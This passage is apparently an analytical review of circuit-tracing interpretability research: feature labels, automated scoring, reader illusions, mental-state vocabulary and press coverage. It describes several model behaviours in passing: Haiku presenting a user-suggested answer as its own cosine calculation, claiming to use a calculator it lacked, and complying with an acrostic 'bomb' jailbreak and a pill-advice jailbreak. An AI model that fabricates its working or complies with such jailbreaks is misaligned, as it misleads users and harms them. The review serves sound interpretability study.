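Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the rows with fully random parts are the fairer control. They score clearly lower on editing, though still surprisingly well. The editing test also trained a mask to choose which features to swap, whereas Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups before seeing the results. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test transcoders and don't claim the same gaps would appear there. Still, their result means that a successful swap is better evidence about what information a group of features carries than about whether each feature is a real unit of the model.

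We found no study that runs the full attribution-graph procedure on a random model as a control, or that compares complete graphs across transcoder seeds or paraphrases of a prompt. A random model wouldn't answer "Austin", but it gives every token some probability, so researchers could still trace a graph back from that word. People who didn't know which network a graph came from could then label its features and describe the reasoning it appears to show. If they often found a path from Dallas through Texas in random networks, finding one in Haiku would be much weaker evidence that Haiku reasons that way.

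Each random network needs its own cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues' estimate for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 implies that training 20 of them would take about 77,000 chip-hours. The control would be practical on a much smaller model. The paraphrase test needs no new training, since a researcher could reword the Dallas prompt in 20 ways and count how many of the graphs contain a Texas step.

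## Do labels and diagrams inform readers or only persuade them?

Critics of circuit tracing suspect that labels account for much of what makes the published graphs convincing. This would be true if people could also read a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin into the graph of a random network. A label may misdescribe its feature, and even with accurate labels, a tidy diagram may lead readers to overestimate how much of the model they understand. Researchers have tested labels many times, mostly with language models as judges. The evidence about readers comes from psychology and from studies of other interpretability tools.

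### How a feature gets its name

Researchers name a feature mainly from the texts on which it is most active. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Their displays also include texts on which a feature is only weakly active. This is a sensible precaution because the strongest examples may look more uniform than the rest.

A label such as "sum ends in 5" implies that the feature is active whenever a sum ends in 5, and only then. Reading the texts that activate the feature checks whether it is also active elsewhere, but not whether it misses some sums that end in 5.

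This helps explain why Ameisen and colleagues thought the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 detected any sum ending in 5. The activating texts fitted both labels. Of the 10,000 sums that exposed the error, 1,000 have an answer ending in 5, but only 100 add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 in that order (200 in either order). The wrong label would therefore have fitted every sum that activated the feature, but 80–90% of the sums the label covered would not have activated it.

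The mistake would also have hidden a step in the computation. Before the threshold, the input to a feature that reads the two numbers directly is a contribution from the first number plus one from the second, plus a constant:

$$h(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c$$

It follows that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above the threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature would therefore also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no single feature of this kind can detect sums of 5 in general. The model needs intermediate features for particular pairs, such as 6 and 9, and later features that combine them. With the wrong label, the graph would show the model reaching the final digit a step too early.

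Ameisen and colleagues also struggled to distinguish features for rough magnitudes at different scales. Some features seemed to respond to only a few inputs, but only because those inputs were common in the texts. They expect labels to be worse in areas like refusals, where nobody can list every input.

The test with twelve "during" prompts checks whether a feature is active everywhere its label implies, and no single feature passed. The features also became narrower as the transcoder grew. A feature can also have exceptions that its label doesn't mention. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities that excludes New York and Los Angeles because more specific features cover them. The texts that activate it would all be about US cities, so readers couldn't tell from them that those two are missing.

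Testing a feature on new, deliberately varied text catches some of these errors. On the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo found a feature in Gemma-2 2B that was most active on "is" and so looked like a detector for that word. On five further prompts, it was also active on "the" and "as" just before the word "capital", so they named it "say capital". The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats every feature description as a hypothesis to test on fresh examples and on "hard negatives", cases that resemble the concept but fall outside it. For the addition feature, 7 + 8 would be a good hard negative because the answer also ends in 5.

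### What automated scores measure

There are too many features for people to check by hand, so researchers usually have a language model score the labels. In one common test, called fuzzing, the model reads a label and a piece of text with some words marked, then judges whether the marked words fit the label. The score averages the model's accuracy on texts where the feature is active and on texts where it isn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

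A simple rule can do very well on this test without reading the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia. The site had cropped the texts around the point where the feature was most active, so the peak fell on the middle word in 91.3% of the active examples. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle word is marked scored 0.979, while the language models that had read the labels scored 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed some of them from the site's code. Under a more cautious assumption about where they fell, the rule still scored 0.880.

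In the few cases where the middle word pointed to the wrong answer (16 for each model), the language models rarely followed it, so they may not have been using the shortcut. But a high score on such a test isn't good evidence that a label is accurate.

In a better test, Chen had a commercial model called Jev predict how active each feature would be on every word of ordinary text, cut at random points. With the real labels, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activity, compared with 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among features. The labels carry real information, but the predictions made with them account for only about a tenth of the variation in activity. Jev's own prediction errors could explain some of the shortfall. The features came from a sparse autoencoder on a small, old model, so the figures don't transfer directly to Anthropic's features.

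Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, scored whole supernodes, which are groups of features. They compared supernodes that people had made in 15 published graphs for Gemma-2 2B with supernodes made by a language model. To score each one, they gave a language model a description of the group and tested whether it could identify which one of ten features belonged to the group and which five of ten texts activated it.

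| Groups | Right feature chosen (chance 10%) | Right texts chosen (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Made by a language model from the 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Made by a language model, 20 addition graphs | 87% | 70% |

Groups made by people scored much higher than random ones, but the test didn't use the names people had given their groups. A language model wrote a new description for every group, so the scores show that the groups made by people are coherent, but not whether their published names are right.

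The groups in the addition row scored well, but someone reading these graphs would learn almost nothing about how the model adds. Across roughly 200 addition prompts, the language model made 1,885 groups, and only 12 had names that described any mechanism of arithmetic. Most of the others were named after digits or symbols in the prompt, and some had vague names like "year digits". Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, and that a coherent group may still be uninformative.

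The same pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one. This is encouraging, but the labeller had seen the prompt and the model's three most likely answers. It was also instructed to produce a "cohesive attribution graph" that brings out the meaning of the prompt, and to drop groups that have no clear connection to it. A labeller working this way will tend to produce a diagram that makes sense even if the computation doesn't. But when Patel and colleagues suppressed the intermediate groups, the probability of the right answer fell, so the groups did affect the answer.

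### Accurate labels with a limited range

A label can fit the texts it came from and fail on others. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Switching alphabets doesn't change a sentence's words or meaning, so a feature for "political leaders" should respond to both versions.

Karne chose features of Gemma-3-27B that had labels describing content and were active on both the English version of a sentence and a Russian paraphrase. The next step was to count how often they were inactive on other versions of the same sentence. At layer 53 of 62, the deepest one tested, the results were:

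| Version of the sentence | Feature inactive |
|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 34.6% |

English and Russian have an advantage because Karne used them to select the features. That can't explain the difference between the two Serbian versions, which probably arises because the model saw less Cyrillic Serbian in training. In a manual check of some of the features that failed, the labels were largely accurate for the texts that activated those features most, so a person reading those texts would not notice the failures.

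When a feature doesn't activate on a sentence, the model may still have represented the sentence's meaning with a related feature. This is a practical problem for auditors, because a monitor built on a feature labelled "deception" could work well in English and miss the same content in another language.

This problem is older than circuit tracing. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reported that a single neuron in BERT could appear to stand for one simple concept in its top examples from one collection of texts, and for a different one in its top examples from another. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) puts the average at 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections. The recommended remedy was to repeat the analysis on several datasets. The problem should affect sparse features less than neurons, because each feature is active on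 fewer inputs, but Karne's results suggest that it still affects them.

### From what activates a feature to what it does

A label in a narrative usually has to describe a feature's effect as well as its trigger. "Say a capital", for example, is a claim about what the feature does to the output. Triggers are easier to describe correctly than effects. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an expert and a language model describe the same eight groups of neurons from the Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how well another language model could use each description to predict what drives a group and how the group affects the possible next words.

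For triggers, the two did about equally well, with average correlations of 0.779 for the expert and 0.774 for the language model. For effects, the expert averaged 0.648 and the language model 0.812. The comparison favours the language model because it made 20 attempts and kept the best-scoring one. The expert's results varied a lot by group. The description of the "Texas" group predicted its effects well (0.951), but the one for "say a capital" did much worse (0.518), even though that label explicitly describes an effect.

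Results from Arora and colleagues also allow a harsher test, which is whether labels can be used to predict the effects of an intervention. They studied a jailbreak that gets the model to give dangerous advice about taking pills. Their software sorted the neurons involved into 20 clusters and labelled them automatically. The researchers then switched clusters off or doubled their activity, and generated 50 replies for each intervention. Without intervention, 28% of replies were harmful.

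| Cluster label | Harmful replies, cluster off | Harmful replies, activity doubled |
|---|---|---|
| "pills safety redirect" | 88% | 20% |
| "medication safety deflection" | 0% | 38% |
| "unsafe pill advice framing" | 56% | 38% |

The first label works well. Switching off something that redirects the model to safety ought to produce more harmful replies, and it did. The other two labels, on their most natural reading, suggest the opposite of what happened. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful replies, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. "Medication safety deflection" does fit the correlations across variants of the prompt, since the jailbreak worked less often the more that cluster contributed. But the label doesn't predict what happens when someone changes the cluster. These labels came from software and describe clusters of neurons, so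 they are little evidence of how accurate Anthropic's hand-made labels are. But anyone who saw only the labelled diagram would have had no way to tell which of the three to trust.

The interventions in the Dallas case are reassuring on this point, although they test the features more directly than the labels. If the "Texas" box had been labelled "southern state", the swap with California would still have produced "Sacramento". An intervention tests a label only when the label leads someone to expect a result that a rival label would not. "Texas" passes such a test because it leads a reader to try swapping in another state's features and to expect that state's capital as the answer.

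### Experiments on people

Even with perfect labels, readers might overestimate what they have learned. Psychologists call a closely related error the illusion of explanatory depth, which is the belief that one can explain something in more detail than one actually can. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure:

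1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

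People rated their understanding of a subject lower after trying to explain it. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). By analogy, readers can probably judge quite well whether they know the capital of Texas, but less well whether they know how a language model retrieves it.

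Some of the drop may be a statistical artefact, because people who happen to rate themselves very high the first time tend to rate themselves lower the second time anyway. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* says researchers disagree about how much of the drop this explains. It also suggests that trust in an authority can strengthen the illusion by leading people to mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. A polished diagram from the company that built the model could easily have this effect.

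*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts produce the result, partly because "How does this work?" can mean either. This proposed cause fits attribution graphs particularly well. The Dallas diagram shows that the model gets from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. It doesn't show how the "Texas" features become active or why they favour Austin over Houston, but a reader may feel that it does. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes the same kind of mistake, in which learners who understand what they can observe assume that they also understand the underlying mechanism.

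An explanation can leave things out without creating an illusion of understanding. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, points out that all scientific explanations are incomplete, and recommends preregistration and formal models to help scientists discover where their understanding fails. An attribution graph misleads readers only if they don't realise how much it omits.

Other experiments have tested whether adding neuroscience or brain images makes a poor explanation more convincing. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) showed people short explanations of psychological findings, some good and some circular, with or without irrelevant information about the brain. Novices and students on a neuroscience course found the explanations, especially the circular ones, more satisfying with the irrelevant information. Experts did not. The evidence about pictures is weaker. McCabe and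 Castel (2008) reported that a brain image made the reasoning in an article seem better, but Michael and colleagues (2013) ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people and found little or no effect. If readers respond to attribution graphs in a similar way, the text of the labels is a bigger concern than the diagram format.

Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed and surveyed data scientists using popular interpretability tools that show how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The participants build such models for a living, so technical training may not protect readers of attribution graphs from similar mistakes.

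Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people without technical training. Participants saw explanations of individual predictions and had to infer how the model behaved in general. They felt less sure of their understanding after the researchers tested it. Readers of an attribution graph face the same task when they try to infer from one prompt about Dallas how a language model recalls facts.

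### The case for readable diagrams

Without labels and grouping, hardly anyone could use the method, because even a pruned graph often has tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues built an interactive display that lets a researcher follow one path at a time and look up the evidence for a feature. They say that even imperfect labels let them find significant structure. They also concede that the graphs capture only a limited part of the computation, and that their published accounts simplify that part.

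Some evidence suggests that simpler representations help people see what is there. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), annotators tried to identify the data patterns that triggered a network's features. They succeeded in 20% more cases when the network's final layer relied on only a few features.

The best argument for labels is that researchers can act on them. In Birardi and Paulo's state swaps, groups of features chosen by label redirected the answer far more often than groups chosen for their influence in the graph. Someone who knew only which features had the most influence would have had little idea which ones to change. Labels therefore inform a researcher who goes on to run the experiment.

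Readers can open the interactive graphs and check the texts behind a label, which is more than most scientific diagrams allow. But Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure how coherent their supernodes are, and left readers to judge. That is hard for someone outside the field, since even the team mislabelled features for adding two numbers.

### A test on readers

None of these experiments on people used attribution graphs, and the tests of graph labels used language models as judges. A direct test would be to ask people to predict the results of interventions. Researchers could use an open model such as Gemma-2 2B, on which they can run interventions whose results nobody has seen.

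Every participant would see the same prompts, boxes and arrows. One group would see the true labels. A second would see false but plausible labels taken from similar features in other graphs, since shuffling the labels within the Dallas graph would produce obvious nonsense. A third would see numbers instead of labels. For each intervention, participants would choose the model's new answer from four options and say how confident they were. Some interventions should have surprising results or no effect, because otherwise people could guess the outcome from the prompt alone. Before and after the predictions, participants would also rate how well they understood the mechanism, as in Rozenblit and Keil's study.

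The test wouldn't need to be large. Suppose people get 60% right with true labels and 45% with none. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.45 \times 0.55)}{(0.60 - 0.45)^2} \approx 170$$

independent answers. Answers from the same person aren't independent. If each participant makes 20 predictions and the correlation between their answers is 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 493. That is 25 people per group, or 75 in all.

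Labels would inform readers if true labels made them more accurate than no labels did. Labels would also persuade readers regardless of truth if false ones raised confidence as much as true ones without improving accuracy. Both could easily happen at once, in which case the labels would be worth keeping, but each would need a measure of its reliability beside it, such as how often it had correctly predicted the effect of an intervention.

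## Words such as planning, knowing and deciding

A label such as "Texas" belongs to particular features, so a researcher can check it against the text that activates them, but a word such as "planning" usually describes a whole mechanism. The graph for the rabbit poem has features for "rabbit" and "habit" and arrows to the features they strengthen, but none for planning. Lindsey and colleagues chose that word to describe the mechanism. The conceptual objection is that throughout circuit tracing, graphs show features raising and lowering other features, and authors add the mental words.

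### The wording and its hedges

Lindsey and colleagues attach a definition or a hedge to most of their mental terms.

| Wording | What the graph shows | Definition or hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning "in its head" | Intermediate features such as "Texas" | A note explains that this means within one pass through the network, not in written working |
| Planning, "considering multiple possibilities" | "Rabbit" and "habit" features active together at the line break | "Signs of" planning, found in about half the poems |
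| "Metacognitive" circuits | Features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features | "Primitive", in quotation marks; a later passage asks whether the model is only guessing what it knows |
| "Bullshitting" | No visible calculation behind a claim to have used a calculator | Used in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of disregard for truth; a hidden calculation remains possible |
| "Motivated reasoning" | A path from the user's suggested answer to the model's working | Defined as tailoring the steps to reach that answer |

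The commentary on individual cases uses these words more loosely. In the jailbreak, Haiku had to join the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb". Lindsey and colleagues write that the model doesn't know what it plans to say until it says it. They are describing a mechanism in which separate groups of features promoted different letters, and the graph showed nothing that combined them into a representation of the request. The team also tested a related explanation for why the model didn't refuse straight after writing the word. Activating a "make a bomb" feature at that point, at ten times its later level, could produce an immediate refusal, but activating more general "bomb" features never made refusal the most likely response. A casual phrase can therefore have a decent experiment behind it, so readers can't judge the evidence by how cautious the wording sounds.

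Saying that Haiku "decided" to comply with the jailbreak hides the fact that the network itself only produces probabilities. After Haiku had started to comply, it still had about a 5% chance of switching to a refusal at one point, and it backed out in about 30% of completions from a slightly later point.

The word "decided" fits better when the outcome is largely settled early. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, report evidence from probes and activation steering that chat-trained models often determine their answer before they write out any reasoning. Saying that a model has "decided" in this sense is a testable claim that its written reasoning will rarely change the answer.

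### The cosine and the suggested answer

Haiku had to work out the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user said they had done the calculation by hand and got 4. Haiku can't compute such a cosine directly, but it wrote 0.8 for the intermediate step, which gives 5 × 0.8 = 4. With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 looks like ordinary rounding, and someone checking the working would have little reason to suspect where it came from.

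According to the graph, the model's 0.8 came from the user's suggestion. Features for the suggested "4" and for the multiplier "5" fed into features for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which promoted the digit 8. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "4 ÷ 5" features or the "say 8" features, the model became less likely to begin with an 8. Suppressing "4", "5" or "divide by 5" also moved its response away from 0.8.

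They then changed the suggested answer. Each time, the model's written working ended at the new suggestion. A comparison problem required the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute. Changing the suggestion there led to some second-guessing, but the model always computed the square root of 64 as 8 and finished with the correct answer. This comparison is the best evidence in the case study because it doesn't depend on features, labels or large doses.

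The finding can be described without mental terms. The user's suggested number and the multiplier together determined the number that the model presented as the value of a cosine. When the user's number changed, the model's working changed too. For a square root that the model could compute, the final answer didn't follow the user's suggestion.

This version keeps every prediction that the team tested. It also predicts that if the user again suggests 4 but the multiplier is 8, the model will write 0.5. When applied to people, the term "motivated reasoning" also implies that they want a particular conclusion. But a person who couldn't compute the cosine might trust the user's figure and work back from it. That person would be wrong to present the result as a calculation, but might have no wish to agree with the user.

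Three further experiments could help separate these explanations:

- **Change the source's reliability.** If the model treats the suggestion as evidence, "I guessed 4" should influence it less than "my calculator gave 4".
- **Change what the user wants.** If the model is trying to please, "I hope it's 4" should influence it more than "someone else got 4, but I hope they're wrong".
- **Suggest something impossible.** An answer of 7 would require a cosine of 1.4, and cosines never exceed 1. A model that weighs the suggestion as evidence should reject it, while one that mechanically works backwards might write 1.4.

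The graph isn't enough to decide between these explanations either, because it is built with attention frozen and so doesn't show why the model attended to the suggestion. Lindsey and colleagues say that features for flattery or for using hints might be involved.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, use "motivated reasoning" differently, for cases where a hint shifts a model's multiple-choice answer and the written reasoning justifies that answer without mentioning the hint. They found that probes could identify such cases in several families of models. Their definition requires the reasoning to omit the hint, whereas Lindsey and colleagues' definition requires the model to work backwards from it. A model could meet either definition without meeting the other, so evidence for one kind of motivated reasoning doesn't automatically support the other.

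### Familiar names and known answers

When asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku responded with an apology and a statement that it couldn't find a record of him. Without the chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to "can't answer" features. Features for the chat format activate these directly, and "unknown name" features also activate them. A competing path promoted the name of a sport but was outweighed.

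For Michael Jordan, features for the name activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. The interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The main reasons to doubt the account are the failed "unknown name" intervention and the high doses mentioned earlier.

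Here the label "known answer" already contains the mental word. It suggests that the feature represents whether the model has the answer, but a feature for familiarity would have looked the same on both prompts. Two questions about research papers help to separate these readings. Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study. When asked about Andrej Karpathy, a better-known researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write.

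| Question | If the features track familiarity | If they track having the answer | Haiku's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Answers | Answers | "Basketball" |
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Declines | Declined |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Declines | Declined |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Answers | Declines | Named the wrong paper |

Only the Karpathy question distinguishes the two readings, and the result favours familiarity. Some "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active on that prompt, and when the team suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

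Described without mental terms, the finding is that familiar names weaken Haiku's default tendency to decline. The claim that the model can "know the extent of its own knowledge" also implies that Haiku will decline whenever it lacks the answer. That prediction failed for Karpathy, so the description without mental terms is better.

One wrong answer doesn't rule out self-monitoring, since people also overestimate what they know about familiar subjects. Lindsey and colleagues add that the "known answer" features seem to respond to more than familiar names. A better test would include obscure people about whom the model knows one fact. If it gives that fact correctly but declines other questions about the same people, familiarity with the name can't be the whole explanation.

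### Arguments against mental words

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint about AI. He criticised researchers for giving parts of their programs flattering names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics". A passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023) suggests calling the main loop "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince someone that it implements part of understanding.

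Circuit tracing is less exposed to this criticism than the programs of the 1970s. Those programmers could name a component before it did anything, whereas Lindsey and colleagues name features after examining when they are active. But McDermott's test still applies. If the "known answer" features were labeled only with a number, the Jordan and Batkin results would show that they suppress an apology, but not that the model had checked whether it had the answer.

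In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the philosopher and AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2022) makes a broader argument that separates the bare network, which predicts the next token, from the system built around it. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan anticipates the reply that training might produce internal mechanisms that deserve words such as "knowledge" and "belief", but answers that the bare network can't check its words against the world, so these mechanisms can't in themselves be sensitive to truth.

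This argument is strongest for the bare network, which circuit tracing studies one token at a time. It is a good reason not to call a feature a belief in the full sense. But training could produce a feature that tracks which questions the network tends to answer correctly, even if the network can't check any particular answer.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says the earlier paper was about the proper use of words, and he rejects the view that language models are "just" next-token predictors. The need for caution decreases as a system gains images, tools or a body. When the cosine prompt didn't suggest an answer, Haiku claimed to use a calculator it didn't have. An agent that ran the calculation and corrected its answer would come closer to the behaviour that "belief" normally describes.

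Brain imaging researchers can go wrong when they infer a mental process from brain activity. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)* (2019) describes this error, known as reverse inference. Researchers see a brain region become active during a task, recall that it was also active during inner speech, and conclude that the task involves inner speech. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the region may take part in many processes.

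Haiku's "can't answer" features are an example of the same difficulty, because they are also active when the model questions the premise of a question. Suppose (with invented numbers) that they are active on 90% of questions where the model lacks the answer and 30% of other questions, and that it lacks the answer to 20% of questions overall. The chance that it lacks the answer when the features are active is then

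$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.43$$

So the more natural reading of the active features would be wrong more often than right.

Interventions show that a feature matters, but they may not show what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' song, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. The silencing had also disturbed circuits downstream, so the immediate loss of song didn't reliably show what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component supposedly performs, then finding an intervention for which rival accounts predict different results. The cosine experiments support the claim that the model divides 4 by 5, but they don't test the claim that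 it wants to agree.

Research on AI "scheming", in which models supposedly pursue hidden goals, has drawn similar criticism. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those researchers celebrated striking examples, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Herbert Terrace later analysed the signing of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs.

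Summerfield and colleagues also question the claim that models "know" when they are being evaluated. The evidence for this claim is that models can tell test transcripts from ordinary conversations. But an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Similarly, a feature can distinguish famous names from obscure ones without representing whether the model has the answer. Circuit tracing has an advantage over the ape research because researchers can change the supposed cause and see what happens.

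### Arguments for keeping them

Dropping mental words might hide what the rabbit poem has in common with other cases. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) want each study to define such words rather than abandon them. For example, they suggest defining "deception" as producing false statements that increase reward while the model has access to the correct information. They also say claims about intentions or mechanisms need interventions and tests of alternative explanations. In the cosine case, researchers have run interventions but have not yet tested the main alternative explanation, trust in the user.

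Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions for planning are a definition of this kind, and they were useful because they excluded most of the rhyming behaviour in Qwen models. A similar definition could settle what "metacognition" means in the known-name case. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes an experiment that grew out of a philosopher's proposals about introspection. Researchers treated a model as having privileged access to itself if it could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs. The same test for Haiku would train a second model on Haiku's past answers and compare how well each predicts which new questions Haiku will get right. If the second model did as well as Haiku, there would be no sign that Haiku has privileged access to its own knowledge.

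Readers may still apply a word's ordinary meaning after it has been defined. "Planning" may suggest deliberation even to someone who has read both conditions. It is therefore safest to give the definition wherever the term appears, which is difficult in a headline claim.

Another defence comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, uses human terms on this basis. An observer who infers an agent's goal from the first half of its actions can predict the second half much better, without having to claim anything about what the agent experiences.

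Under the intentional stance, a word is justified only as far as the predictions made with it succeed. "The model is trying to reach the user's answer" predicts well in the cosine example when the user's suggested answer is varied, while "the model knows what it knows" fails in the Karpathy example. Anyone can check both results from the text alone, so predictive success doesn't show that the graph is right. The graph has to support a more specific claim about how the model produces the behaviour.

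Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe what such a mechanism might look like for understanding. They distinguish three levels: grasping a concept by connecting its many forms, connecting concepts into facts about the world, and finding a principle that unifies many facts. Drawing on other philosophers, they say that the first level requires a feature that both responds to a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and helps cause the model's behaviour in a way that explains why the model succeeds. Their evidence includes an experiment on another Claude model, in which researchers fixed a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and the model described itself as the bridge.

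Such a large intervention is weak evidence about the feature's normal role. Beckmann and Queloz also accept that models mix these mechanisms with simpler shortcuts. For instance, Haiku's answer "Basketball" drew on features for Michael Jordan, which look like knowledge of a fact, and on a general path that promotes the names of sports and would help with any athlete.

They also discuss the criterion that it must be possible to apply a concept wrongly. On one theory, a feature makes an error when it is active outside the situation that training selected it to represent. This theory is hard to apply to the "known answer" features. Their activity on the Karpathy prompt was an error if their function is to represent having an answer, but not if it is to represent familiarity. Deciding which function they have would require evidence about how training shaped them, which a graph of one prompt doesn't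 contain.

### Causes, capacities and minds

"Haiku plans its rhymes" could mean that, in one poem, certain features caused the ending and the words before it. It could also mean that Haiku has a general ability to plan, or that it has a mind in which it holds a goal and thinks about how to reach it. Each reading needs different evidence.

The interventions on the rabbit poem and the cosine prompt support the causes proposed from the graphs. The known-name experiments are evidence of a switch that affects whether Haiku answers, but they probably don't support a complete account of it.

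Claims about general capacities have mixed support. The 25 sampled poems provide some evidence that Haiku plans rhymes beyond the rabbit poem, but the open models differ widely, so "language models plan their rhymes" is too broad. For motivated reasoning, Mirtaheri and Belkin's results suggest that unacknowledged hints influence many models, but not that those models calculate backwards from the hint as Haiku did. An earlier study by Ferrando and colleagues also found features for known and unknown entities that could cause refusals or invented answers, which supports a general ability to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar entities. Showing an ability to judge what one knows would require the harder tests, and the Karpathy answer is modest evidence against it.

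The experiments don't establish whether Haiku has a mind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that human-like text makes it tempting to assume human-like processes, even though people and models often solve problems differently. But a different process wouldn't rule out a mind. The graphs record which features affected which others, and the interventions measure changes in features and words. Someone who thinks Haiku has experiences and someone who thinks it has none could expect the same results from every experiment described here.

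## What the press reported

Most people who have heard that Claude plans its rhymes probably haven't read the papers, so they may have missed the definitions and caveats. They learned of it from Anthropic's announcement, news articles, videos or posts. Comparing a handful of articles with the papers shows who dropped which caveats and who added new claims, though so few articles can't measure public opinion.

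### Anthropic's own summary

The papers came out together with Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a post for general readers. In it, Anthropic wrote that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools. The post didn't mention that the researchers gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their prompts, or that the graphs describe a substitute model. The remark about artefacts is the closest it came to mentioning the substitute model.

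The findings that follow these caveats are less guarded. Anthropic wrote that Claude "sometimes" thinks in a space shared between languages and "on occasion" builds an argument to agree with the user, but it wrote without qualification that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead". Lindsey and colleagues had found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, and one such word, "rabbit", is only the seventh in its line. Anthropic also described the tasks as "representative of ten crucial model behaviors", while the paper calls its cases a biased sample.

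Public accounts simplified the Dallas example the most. In its announcement for general readers, Anthropic said that the model combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". Someone who read only the announcement would think the researchers had ruled out a direct path from Dallas to Austin, but they had reported one alongside the two-step path.

The section on familiar names is also selective. Anthropic reported that suppressing the "unknown name" features can make the model invent a sport for Michael Batkin. It left out the failed reverse test on the Michael Jordan prompt, and it described declining to answer as Claude's default behaviour without explaining that this depends on the chat format.

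Two months later, Anthropic released its software with a short note, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which describes attribution graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps a model took. The papers sometimes omit this caveat. On the day they appeared, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quoted one such line, in which *Circuit Tracing* states that the graphs can trace "the chain of intermediate steps that a model uses".

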